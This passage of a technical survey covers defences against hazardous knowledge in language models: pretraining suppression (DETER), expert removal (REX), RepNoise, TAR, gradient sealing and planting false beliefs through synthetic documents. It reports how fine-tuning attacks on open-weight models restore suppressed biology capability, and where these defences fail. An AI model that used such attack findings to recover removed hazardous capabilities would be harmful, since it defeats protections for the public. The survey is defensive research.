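REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for every token. REX copies the eight experts in each layer that are used most heavily for hazardous text relative to general text. In further training, only the copies are updated on hazardous text. On general text, the copies are switched off and only the originals are updated. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

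On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Putting the copied experts back raised the biology score to 80.8%, which shows that they held, or at least gave access to, most of what the model had lost. On another model, Intern-S2, RMU caused most of the drop. Deleting the experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. RMU's effects are easy to reverse, so the model may still contain knowledge that it appeared to lose in the second step.

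Jin and colleagues report that the removal survives fine-tuning. After training on 250 million tokens of general instructions, Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on biology with REX, while with RMU alone its score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they reattached the removable experts before this training and deleted them again afterward, so that whatever the model relearned about biology could collect in the experts. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the experts, so any fine-tuning they do would change the remaining parameters. Even with the experts attached during fine-tuning, Intern-S2's biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

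## Training against the material while the model learns

A developer who filters virology out of the training data, or deletes the parameters that absorbed it, gives the model no training signal about virology. How the model handles virology text then depends on what it happened to learn from the rest of the data.

In the one-parameter model, a deleted virology paper produces no gradient, so it doesn't change w. But the corpus still contains general biology, perhaps including the sentence "The hormone acts on the cell by binding to a receptor". Training on that sentence raises w, which also sets the probability of "receptor" in the sentence about the virus. The model therefore gets better at predicting a virology sentence it has never read. A filter could prevent this only by removing the text about hormones too.

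A step of gradient ascent on the virology sentence pushes w back down, but it also makes the model worse at hormones, because one parameter can't treat the two sentences differently. Real models have enough parameters to separate them at least partly, so the practical question is how much knowledge the developer wants to keep but must give up for a given amount of protection. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, takes such steps throughout pretraining, using documents that a filter has already removed.

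### Learning from bad examples

Researchers used negative signals in pretraining before anyone applied them to dangerous knowledge. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) wanted models to avoid offensive sentences, personal details such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, scored every sentence or line of code automatically, and compared five ways of using the scores.

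Unlikelihood training was the most direct negative signal among the five. On acceptable text, it minimises the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. On bad text, it minimises −ln(1 − p), which lowers p. In the one-parameter model, the gradient of this second loss is p, so the push weakens as p approaches zero. Gradient ascent pushes with a strength of 1 − p, so its push grows as p falls, and the method has no built-in stopping point.

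Unlikelihood training greatly reduced offensive text but had only a slight effect on personal details and code style. When another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output, unlikelihood training produced the most robust model for offensive text and the least robust for personal details. Unlikelihood training against offensive text also left the model very bad at predicting the last word of a passage.

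Conditional training did best overall. It places a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, and the user later prompts the model with the "good" marker. This cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with little loss of ability. It would not prevent a model from acquiring a capability, though, because the model still learns from the bad text as usual, and anyone with the weights could supply the "bad" marker.

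Korbak and colleagues also tested timing, which is more relevant to prevention, by switching ordinary models to conditional training partway through pretraining. The average score on personal details was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when it covered the last half of the data, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Models switched later also received less feedback in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of more feedback.

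### The DETER procedure

For DETER, Glarou and Jaggi first trained a classifier on 50,000 web documents that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much more complex open model, had labelled as medical or not. They used the classifier to rank the documents in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, by how medical they looked, then cut the ranking at two points.

The first cut determines which documents the model never learns from. Glarou and Jaggi removed the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. On a test set, this caught 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of what it removed was medical. The second cut determines which documents the model trains against, and it takes only the top of the ranking, up to 5% of all tokens. At this threshold, 94% of the documents were medical, but the cut caught only about half of all the medical documents. The second cut needs higher precision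 because its mistakes do more damage. If a biology page lands in the removed 20%, the model misses the chance to learn from it, but if the page lands in the top 5%, the model learns to predict it badly.

Pretraining runs on the remaining 80%. Every 50 steps, the developer takes one suppression step on a batch of the most medical documents:

θ_new = Update(θ, ∇L_F(θ); c × η_t)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters. L_F is the suppression loss, which for gradient ascent is the average of ln p over the tokens in the batch, so it gets smaller as the model's predictions get worse. ∇L_F is its gradient. Update means one step of the optimizer, η_t is the learning rate that pretraining is using at step t, and c, the suppression strength, makes the suppression step larger than an ordinary one. With the simplest optimizer, the rule becomes

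θ_new = θ − c × η_t × ∇L_F(θ)

In the one-parameter model, setting η_t to 0.1 and c to 5 gives an effective step size of 0.5, so one suppression step lowers the probability of "receptor" from 0.27 to 0.20, as before. The next 50 steps are ordinary training on retained text, which repairs some of the damage to the model's knowledge of hormones and everything else.

Glarou and Jaggi used a strength of 5, except in their largest model, where they used 3. That model trained on about 20 billion tokens in batches of 327,680, which works out to roughly 1,260 suppression steps. These steps add about 2% to the computation.

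DETER also needs separate optimizer statistics for ordinary and suppression steps. Optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and some also keep averages of the squared gradients, to smooth the direction and set the size of each step. If the two kinds of step shared these averages, each would interfere with the other. For example, if the optimizer keeps 95% of its running average at each step, a gradient from a suppression step would still have about 60% of its weight ten steps later, when the model is supposed to be learning general text. Keeping separate averages takes between a third and a half more memory for training.

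Glarou and Jaggi tested the method without this separation. In a model of 113 million parameters, shared statistics raised the loss on medical papers 10.99 above an unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 for separate statistics. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and recovery took about as much training in both versions. Shared statistics also raised the loss on biology abstracts by 25.60, compared with 0.57 for separate statistics. Comparing the two versions by medical loss alone would therefore have led a developer to choose the wrong one.

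### Three to twenty times the fine-tuning

Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery in much the same way as Rathi and Radford. They fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, and counted the tokens it took to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers.

The table compares suppression with document filtering alone, with Rathi and Radford's token removal, and with RMU applied to the filtered model after pretraining. The last three columns show the amount of further training needed to recover the capability under each method, divided by the amount needed under document filtering at the same model size.

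| Parameters | Filtering alone (million tokens) | DETER (million tokens) | DETER ÷ filtering | Token removal ÷ filtering | RMU ÷ filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.05 | 1.26 | 1.34 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.07 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.53 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.36 | 2.16 | 1.47 |

At every model size, capabilities suppressed with DETER took the most training to recover, and DETER's lead grew with model size. Even so, the longest recovery took only about 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining. Part of DETER's growing lead over filtering came from filtering getting weaker. Between the two largest models, the training needed to recover from DETER rose by about a third, while the ratio of that amount to the amount needed after filtering rose by half. Those two models also used different suppression strengths,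 so the change between them can't be attributed to size alone.

One comparison isolates the effect of intervening during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi took the filtered model with 521 million parameters and applied gradient ascent after pretraining, on the same medical documents, with a penalty for changing its predictions on general text. Its recovery cost was 1.06 times that of filtering, compared with 13.53 times for DETER, at a similar loss on general text. The same training signal evidently has a much larger effect when applied alongside ordinary training. The reason is less clear, and they leave it to future work on the models' internal representations.

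The results are less favourable to DETER when the models are tested on answering questions. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models well past the recovery point and measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on medical exams. DETER stayed ahead of document filtering to the end, but token removal caught up with it at both sizes. So DETER's large advantage over token removal holds for predicting the text of medical papers but may not last for using the knowledge in them. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining DETER with token removal but haven't tried it.

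Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. The figures in the table average three fine-tuning runs, but those differ only in the order of the attacker's data, so they don't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs. The jump from 4 times to 13.5 times between 224 and 521 million parameters could be partly luck. However, the results at all four sizes are in the same direction, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

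Medicine is also a proxy domain, and an unusually broad one. Glarou and Jaggi say their results don't establish the same trend for hazardous capabilities, other subjects or larger models. They didn't vary the quality of the classifier or the choice of documents to train against. A developer targeting a narrow branch of virology would have far fewer documents for the suppression steps, and might miss whole topics within that branch.

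### What suppression costs

Suppression had little effect on how well the model predicted general text. DETER raised the loss on this text by 0.01 to 0.04 compared with the unfiltered model. Filtering alone had slightly lowered the loss, so adding suppression raised it by 0.03 to 0.06, which means the model gave the correct next token about 3% to 6% less probability on average.

Biology performance fell more, since biology is the retained subject closest to medicine. In the largest model, filtering raised the loss on correct answers to biology exam questions by 0.44, DETER by 0.59, token removal by 1.01 and RMU by 1.13. The filtered model gave each token of a correct biology answer about 64% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it, and the DETER model gave it about 55%. For medical answers, the figures were 28% and less than 2%.

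The damage was much less selective in the smallest model. Its loss on biology abstracts rose slightly more than its loss on PubMed papers, and its loss on biology exam answers rose by 1.01, about twice as much as with filtering alone. The extra harm to biology from adding suppression shrank with each increase in model size, from 0.52 in the smallest model to 0.15 in the largest, though the weaker suppression setting probably explains some of the last drop. Larger models may have more capacity to keep medicine and biology separate.

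Raising c makes a model more resistant to relearning the material, but only up to a point. In tests at the three smaller sizes, moderate increases made the models harder to reteach and added little loss on general text. Further increases raised that loss but made the models hardly any harder to reteach. Larger models became more resistant before reaching this point.

The attack also harmed the model's general performance. Once fine-tuning had brought the 521-million-parameter DETER model level with the unfiltered model on PubMed papers, its loss on general exam questions was 0.71 above the unfiltered model's, up from 0.28 before the attack. The filtered model's gap rose only from 0.06 to 0.15. The DETER model also did worse on medical answers, with a loss 2.32 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.54 for the filtered model. Matching the unfiltered model on medical papers therefore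 didn't restore the ability to answer medical questions. The same was true of token removal, which needed far less fine-tuning to reach that point.

### Seven ways to push

Gradient ascent has a poor reputation as a method of post-hoc unlearning because it tends to damage general abilities. It also gives the model no alternative to aim for. It makes "receptor" less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six suppression objectives that are gentler or more specific:

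- Truncated gradient ascent stops pushing once a token is less likely than it would be if the model guessed evenly among all tokens.
- Local entropy pulls the 5,000 highest-scoring tokens toward the average score.
- Maximum entropy aims for an even spread of probability, as MaxEnt does.
- Uniform-target self-distillation lowers the actual token to the probability of an even guess and keeps the relative probabilities of the others.
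- Past-self distillation trains the model to imitate its own earlier version, from 5% of the way through pretraining.
- Small-model distillation trains it to imitate a model of 61 million parameters that has never seen the filtered documents.

Of these methods, gradient ascent gave the best balance between making medical ability hard to recover and keeping loss on general text low. At roughly the same general loss, recovering the ability took twice as much retraining after gradient ascent as after filtering, and 1.4 times as much after past-self distillation. Imitating an earlier or smaller model seems more sensible, because it aims for the predictions of a model that knows little medicine, much as Lee and colleagues' imitation of an oracle did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary pretraining already supplies the positive signal, so the suppression step only has to oppose medical predictions,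 and a more detailed target adds assumptions that don't help.

The evidence for this ranking is limited. The comparison used the smallest model, the AdamW optimizer instead of the one in the main experiments, and one fine-tuning run per model. When Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison for the best objectives at 224 million parameters, gradient ascent still appeared to perform best.

Gradient ascent on a whole document also makes the model less likely to predict the document's harmless words. Glarou and Jaggi tried applying it only to tokens that a classifier had marked as medical. This preserved slightly more of the model's biology performance, but it also made the medical capability easier to recover. In the smallest model, recovery took 2.4 to 2.9 times as much training as it did after filtering, down from 3.05 times. They suspect that mislabeled tokens explain some of this drop. Almost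 three-quarters of the tokens in these documents were medical, so there was little harmless text to protect.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppression without filtering the corpus. In the smallest model this still made the knowledge harder to recover, but much less efficiently than suppression and filtering together. Without the filter, ordinary steps teach the model medicine while suppression steps train against it. They warn that a larger model might have enough capacity to keep the knowledge while learning not to show it, which is also the weakness of post-hoc unlearning. Nobody has tested this at larger sizes, and until then it seems safer to treat suppression as an addition to filtering.

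### When to start

Korbak and colleagues' results suggest starting early, but DETER's recovery costs were higher when suppression started late. Glarou and Jaggi started suppression at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through, or 60% through. They spaced the suppression steps more closely in the runs that started later, so that every run had the same number, and adjusted the strength of the steps to keep the loss on general text about equal across runs. The table gives recovery cost as a multiple of the recovery cost with filtering.

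| Parameters | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | not tested | 16.01 |

The closer spacing doesn't explain the advantage. When Glarou and Jaggi used it from the beginning in the smallest model, recovery took 2.77 times as much training as it did after filtering, even though the model went through more suppression steps.

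Starting late did more harm to the model's biology answers. At 521 million parameters, the loss on those answers rose by 1.02 with a late start and 0.70 with an early one, and the early start kept about 85% of the resistance. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that an early start is better for larger models. They suggest that a model early in training hasn't yet formed separate representations of medicine and other subjects, so training against medicine also affects features those subjects share. Larger models, they say, form separate representations sooner. This explanation is a guess, and they have no comparison of start times for the largest model.

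In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied how the timing of interventions affects a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. As interventions, they rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger, added examples of refusals and, for some models, put a warning marker inside harmful text. They trained each model only on safe text until the interventions began, which was 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training, or never.

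The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the models were safest when the interventions started 20% or 60% of the way through training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best result. The second method, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations and drops those most likely to lead to the warning marker. It worked best when the marker was in the training data from the start, probably because the model had longer to learn which text the marker goes with.

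With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering does little to change dispositions, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests. Models that started the intervention earlier also saw more intervention data, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. Sam and colleagues reply that their models did not get steadily safer as they saw more of this data. The results are more mixed than Glarou and Jaggi suggest when they cite this work as showing that an earlier start generally makes models more robust to fine-tuning.

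Rathi and Radford's token masking, by contrast, became much less effective when it started late. This is probably because the model learns medicine until masking begins, whereas DETER applies its filter from the first step and delays only the suppression. Delaying suppression is therefore much less risky than delaying the filter.

### Teaching falsehoods

A developer could train the model on false text about the same subject instead of making the true text less likely. O'Brien and colleagues expected this to strengthen their filter. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite Li and colleagues' papers on hazardous biology in two ways. In the subtler version, it changed numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms and genes so that a layperson wouldn't notice. In the cruder version, it kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the content with school-level vocabulary about cells. The example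 in its instructions turned the anthrax bacterium into a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". The researchers then mixed the false papers into the annealing phase.

The false papers slightly slowed the model's relearning in a fine-tuning attack, but only when the researchers measured it with multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, the papers were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the papers may have made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better. They also suggest that the models may never have formed a consistent false belief, because Claude rewrote each passage separately and nothing kept the falsehoods consistent with one another.

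The first explanation fits how training works. A model trained on "The virus enters the cell by binding to a ribosome" learns a wrong ending, but it also gets practice at predicting "virus", "cell" and "binding", and at writing sentences about infection. Gradient ascent on the true sentence lowers the probability of all those words together, which is also why it harms the model's knowledge of biology.

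O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar against harmful requests in general. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues to comply with such requests but give instructions that wouldn't work. This was also largely ineffective, while circuit breaking worked on the same models.

The idea came from *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), an earlier proof of concept by Anthropic's alignment team that O'Brien and colleagues describe as successful. In that method, a language model writes many documents that all refer to one chosen false claim, and the developer fine-tunes the target model on them. One proposed use is to overwrite hazardous knowledge with errors. The documents support a single claim from many angles, whereas the papers O'Brien and colleagues used contained thousands of unrelated errors, each with little support.

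Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of how deeply a model holds an implanted fact, and found that this kind of fine-tuning often produces a genuine belief but sometimes doesn't. Even if the method were reliable, a developer would have to identify every claim that matters and repeat the process for each one, and a subject like virology contains a great many. Gradient ascent needs only documents on the subject.

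## Making a finished model hard to teach

Filtering and DETER work only for a developer who controls pretraining. A developer who has only a finished model can still adjust its parameters so that later fine-tuning on the target domain fails or is harder. If the model already knows the subject, the developer first suppresses that knowledge with post-hoc unlearning, then tries to stop fine-tuning from restoring it.

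After release, the attacker chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of training steps, so the developer controls only the starting point. A model's ignorance of virology isn't enough to make the subject hard to teach. A reference model that has never read a virology paper still knows English and general biology, which help it learn virology when somebody supplies the papers. Preemptive unlearning tries to produce a model that learns virology more slowly than the reference model does.

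### No better than a blank network

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues set an early version of this goal in 2022. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training a model so that an adversary would do as well to start from scratch. They measured the attacker's advantage as

advantage = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θ_random, Dₙ))

Here θ is the released model's parameters, θ_random is a random set of parameters, Dₙ is the attacker's n examples, f is a fine-tuning procedure and M is performance on the harmful task. Each maximum is over all the procedures the attacker can try. If the best procedure reaches 85% from the released model and 60% from the random one, the advantage is 25 points. The developer wants the advantage to be zero or less. Henderson and colleagues also defined a version that counts computation instead of data, but didn't test it.

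Meta-learned adversarial censoring simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training. In an inner loop, it fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps. In an outer loop, it adjusts the model's starting parameters so that this fine-tuning produces a model that is worse at the harmful task. It also trains the model normally on a wanted task, because otherwise the easiest solution would be to ruin the whole network.

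Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the very small language model BERT-tiny, using short professional biographies. The model had to identify each person's profession but resist learning to identify their gender. The researchers replaced the pronouns with "they", since otherwise even a blank network could learn to identify gender from ten examples. The attacker then tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings. The treated model learned to identify gender about as badly as a blank network did, and still identified professions well. Removing gender information without rehearsing any fine-tuning had no visible effect after the attack. Rehearsing 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough, although the attacker could take up to 1,000.

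This was a small demonstration on one task that the developer had chosen in advance and had data for. The model also trained directly on professions, so the experiment doesn't show that it could still learn other harmless tasks.

### Distance and slope

Fine-tuning takes longer if the model starts further from the attacker's goal or if each step moves it less. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) bases its defence on a mathematical version of this idea, in which the chance of reaching harmful parameters depends on the difference in loss and on the gradients along the way.

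Gradient ascent increases the distance an attacker has to move the weights, but it doesn't shrink the gradient that moves them. In the one-parameter model, suppose the developer pushes w from −1 to −10, so that the model gives "receptor" almost no probability. The attacker's gradient is p − 1, which is now almost exactly −1, as steep as it can be, so each early step moves w further than a step starting at −1 would. With a learning rate of 0.5, the attacker returns w to −1 in about 19 steps.

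Rosati and colleagues' method, often shortened to RepNoise, therefore adds a third term to the usual two:

L = L_harmless + α × L_noise − β × L_harmful

The first term preserves performance on harmless text, and the last is gradient ascent on harmful text. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. Lowering it at every layer, rather than just one as in RMU, is meant to remove any information that later layers could use to rebuild a harmful answer.

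They also listed four conditions for calling a model immunized. It should resist harmful fine-tuning, keep its other abilities, resist harmful examples that the developer didn't use, and remain trainable on harmless data. Their main test used Llama-2-7B-chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and a classifier that scored its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. After the strongest attack, which used 10,000 examples, the untreated model scored 0.73, one treated with gradient ascent 0.77, and the RepNoise model 0.12.

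A blank network scored 0.82 after the same attack, because it had learned to copy the style of the examples. The score therefore measures how harmful an answer sounds, which is closer to a disposition than to a capability.

RepNoise's protection did not hold up well when other researchers tested it. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed the defence TAR, ran five fine-tuning attacks on a RepNoise model, which then complied with 74.5% of harmful requests on average. An ordinary refusal-trained model complied with 72.5%, though it was a Llama 3 model rather than a Llama 2. Results also depend heavily on the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a rerun of one attack on RepNoise with three seeds, which gave harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9. A newer defence, BECON, scored between 24.6 and 27.5, so a test using only the first seed would have ranked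 RepNoise higher.

### Rehearsing the attack on a large model

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought Henderson and colleagues' rehearsals to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, starts from a model whose hazardous knowledge an ordinary method has already suppressed. It then repeats the following steps 750 times:

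1. Fine-tune the current model on target-domain text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the attacked model predicts target-domain text, and compute the gradient that would make it worse.
3. Apply that gradient to the parameters from before the attack, together with one that preserves performance on retained text.

The third step is an approximation. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting parameters would alter the result of the attack's 64 steps takes too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as making the same change to the parameters wherever it starts.

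The choice of loss in the second step affected how long the resistance lasted. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximize the attacker's loss, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the rehearsed attack and then fell. When they instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its probability evenly over all tokens, the resistance lasted through the whole rehearsed attack.

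TAR was tested against 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, average accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 35.2% with TAR, compared with 64.9% with RMU and 70.5% for the original model. On chemistry and cybersecurity, accuracy with TAR stayed within four percentage points of random guessing. TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training.

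TAR lowered accuracy on retained subjects by 10.6 points on average. The biology version lost 12.6 points, which is 30% of that model's margin over guessing. These figures understate the damage because multiple-choice questions don't require the model to write. In Che and colleagues' tests, the TAR model had largely lost the ability to write.

Other researchers have doubted how long such defences last. In the best-known critique, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues presented several case studies and warned against relying too heavily on these methods in their current state. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on open-weight models, cites a large gap between developers' results and those of independent testers. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent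 testers find that they resist several hundred. In the benchmark's own tests, defences added during alignment, the stage that trains a model to behave safely, mostly failed.

### What counts as a successful attack

Most of this work starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Kemou Li, Qizhou Wang and colleagues also consider models that have never had it, and define what a defence must achieve.

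Let θ_o be the original parameters and θ_rel the released ones. An attack A turns the released parameters into θ_atk, using data from the target domain that the developer hasn't seen. Write T(θ) for performance on the target domain and R(θ) for performance on the retained one. The attack succeeds if, averaged over the attacker's possible data and the randomness of training,

T(θ_atk) > ε_f and R(θ_atk) > ε_u

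where ε_f is the most target-domain ability the developer will tolerate and ε_u is the least general ability that leaves a usable model. The released model is preemptively unlearned against a class of attacks if no attack in the class succeeds and

R(θ_rel) ≥ R(θ_o) − ε_r

where ε_r is the general ability the developer is willing to give up.

Suppose the original model scores 60% on a general exam, and the developer sets ε_f at 35%, ε_u at 50% and ε_r at 2 points. The released model must score at least 58% on the general exam. An attacker who gets it to 45% on virology succeeds if it still scores 55% on the general exam, but not if it scores only 48%.

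Kemou Li and colleagues exclude the last case because a model that loses its general abilities may have only memorized the attacker's data. But somebody who wants help with a pathogen may not care whether the model can still answer history questions. The definition covers attackers who want a good all-round model, though a specialised one could be dangerous enough.

### Why a low score can hide a steep slope

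Kemou Li and colleagues next ask how much an attacker can gain from one training step. Let S be a smooth measure of target-domain ability and g the gradient of the attacker's loss at the released parameters. One step with learning rate η changes S by

ΔS ≤ η × K × ‖Πg‖ + (terms of order η²)

Π keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in directions affecting the target domain, ‖ ‖ measures the length of that part, and K limits how quickly S can change as the parameters move. Ordinary unlearning lowers S, but the right-hand side of the bound depends on the gradient rather than S, and two models with the same S can have very different gradients.

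They give a small network as an example, and the part of it that handles the target domain has two parameters, u and w. The first controls how strongly the network responds to a target-domain input, and the second how much of that response reaches the output, so the output is w × u. The attacker wants an output of 1 and minimises ½(wu − 1)². The gradient is

(wu − 1) × u for w, and (wu − 1) × w for u

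Suppose two released models both have w = 0, but u is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Both output zero, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises w to 0.1 in the first model and to 0.01 in the second, and u doesn't change in either. The outputs become 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the same step changes the first model's output a hundred times as much.

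That advantage shrinks as the attacker takes more steps. Once w is above zero, u starts to grow, which makes each later step more effective. The first model's output passes 0.5 after 6 steps and the second's after 31, so a hundredfold difference in the first step becomes about a fivefold difference in the number of steps. The bound covers only a single small step, so it explains why suppression can fail but can't show that a defence will survive a long attack.

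### Finding the channels and closing them

A developer could penalise the size of the attacker's gradient directly, but this requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Kemou Li and colleagues' method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, uses a property of the activation function instead.

In models such as Llama and Qwen, each channel of an MLP has a gate. The gate computes a number u from the text and applies the SiLU function, u / (1 + e^(−u)). The gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this function at u. The slope is 0.5 when u is 0, about −0.05 when u is −4, and about −0.001 when u is −9. Training on text that makes u very negative therefore barely changes the gate's weights.

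The method has three stages. First, the developer makes a disposable copy of the model and briefly fine-tunes it on some target-domain text, for 100 steps in the configurations that the paper lists. Next, the developer compares the copy with the original on the same text and finds the gates whose inputs rose most. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, this meant four layers and 5% of the channels in each, or 1,232 gates. Finally, the developer throws away the copy, returns to the original parameters and trains with the loss

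L = L_suppress + λ_s × L_seal + λ_r × L_retain

The first term makes target-domain answers less likely, and the last term preserves general ability. L_seal is the average of max(0, u − τ)² over the chosen gates, where u is a gate's input and τ is a negative threshold. If τ is −4 and a gate's input is −1, the penalty is 9, and training pushes the input down. Once the input falls below −4, the penalty is zero and no longer pushes it down.

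TAR also rehearses the attack, but it does so hundreds of times and trains on the result of each rehearsal. Gradient sealing rehearses once and uses the result only to choose where to intervene, so it depends on the attacker's data using the same gates. Kemou Li and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors. They ranked the channels in each layer by how much they moved in the rehearsal, and again by how much they moved when the model learned other facts about the same authors. The correlation between the rankings was 0.617, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

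Blocking learning through the highest-ranked 10% of channels in every layer cut what the model learned by 24%, more than blocking the same number of randomly chosen channels did. So the ranking finds channels that matter, but about three-quarters of the learning still happened without them.

### Results on twenty invented authors

The main experiments use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. Kemou Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 180 of the authors and made the other 20 the target domain. The developer had ten questions about each of the 20, and the attacker had ten different ones. In a second version, the developer had the attacker's questions.

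The table shows extraction strength after the attacker has gone through the data five times. Extraction strength is the longest stretch at the end of an answer that the model predicts correctly, as a percentage of the answer's length, so lower is better for the developer. The eight other defences were baselines, including RMU, NPO and RepNoise.

| Model | No defence | Best other defence, different questions | Gradient sealing, different questions | Gradient sealing, same questions |
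|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

When the questions differed, gradient sealing beat the other defences on five of the six models, usually by a point or less. It gave no protection on the largest model, which learned almost everything, or on the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

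Protection was much stronger when the developer had the attacker's questions, but little of that came from sealing. On the five smaller models, NPO, which only suppresses the answers, came within half a point of gradient sealing. A version of NPO that looks for parameters where small changes have little effect did better than gradient sealing on four of the six models. A real developer won't know exactly which facts an attacker will teach, so the test where the developer had different questions is more informative, though those questions were still about the same 20 authors.

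Kemou Li and colleagues also report the attacker's best result among checkpoints that keep at least 90% of the original model's general ability. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, gradient sealing cuts this from 50.8% to 3.8%. That drop overstates the protection, because the same model reached 19.9% after five passes, at a checkpoint that must have failed the 90% test. The researchers adjusted every defended model to keep at least 95% of the original's ability at release, so a model that starts at 95% can lose only half as much ability as an undefended one before its results stop counting. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the attacker's best result is higher with gradient sealing (86.2%) than with no defence (53.7%).

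Kemou Li and colleagues examined the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model most closely. After ten passes of the attack, its extraction strength was 5.4% with the full method, 5.8% without the sealing term and 6.9% with no defence. Sealing random gates also gave 5.8%, so the choice of gates matters. But the fully defended model started lower, at 3.4%, and gained 2.0 points during the attack, while the undefended one started at 6.0% and gained only 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show slower learning. The test is also weak, because the attack taught even the undefended model very little.

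The seal was only partial, and the attack weakened it. On the attacker's questions, the average size of the slope at the chosen gates fell from 0.40 to 0.31 before release, then rose to 0.37 during the attack. Similarly, in the two-parameter example, learning gradually restores the response that the developer had reduced.

Sealing harmed other abilities less than TAR did. Three sealed models learned from economics text nearly as well as undefended ones. When the sealed 2-billion-parameter Qwen model was attacked after this harmless training, it still had lower extraction strength than its undefended counterpart. However, every result comes from a single run. For the detailed analyses, Kemou Li and colleagues chose settings based on how well those settings had performed against the attack, which a developer can't do before release.

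### Results on WMDP

Zephyr-7B, the model used in the WMDP experiment, already had the hazardous knowledge, so the experiment tests whether removal lasts. Kemou Li and colleagues gave half of the hazardous documents to the developer and half to the attacker. After 125 attack steps, the undefended model answered 65.4% of the biology questions and 43.8% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. With gradient sealing, the scores were 34.1% and 30.2%.

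RMU did almost as well on biology, at 34.8%. With 1,273 questions, each score is uncertain by about 1.3 points from chance alone, so the difference means little. RMU did slightly better on the paper's two other biology measures.

RMU withstood this attack, which is a reason to doubt the attack's strength. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the accuracy that a Zephyr-7B model had lost to RMU, and attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues raised the accuracy of a Llama 3 model treated with RMU from 31.2% back to 64.9%. If the attack used here was too weak to undo even RMU, it can't show whether gradient sealing would survive a stronger one.

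### Attacks outside the named class

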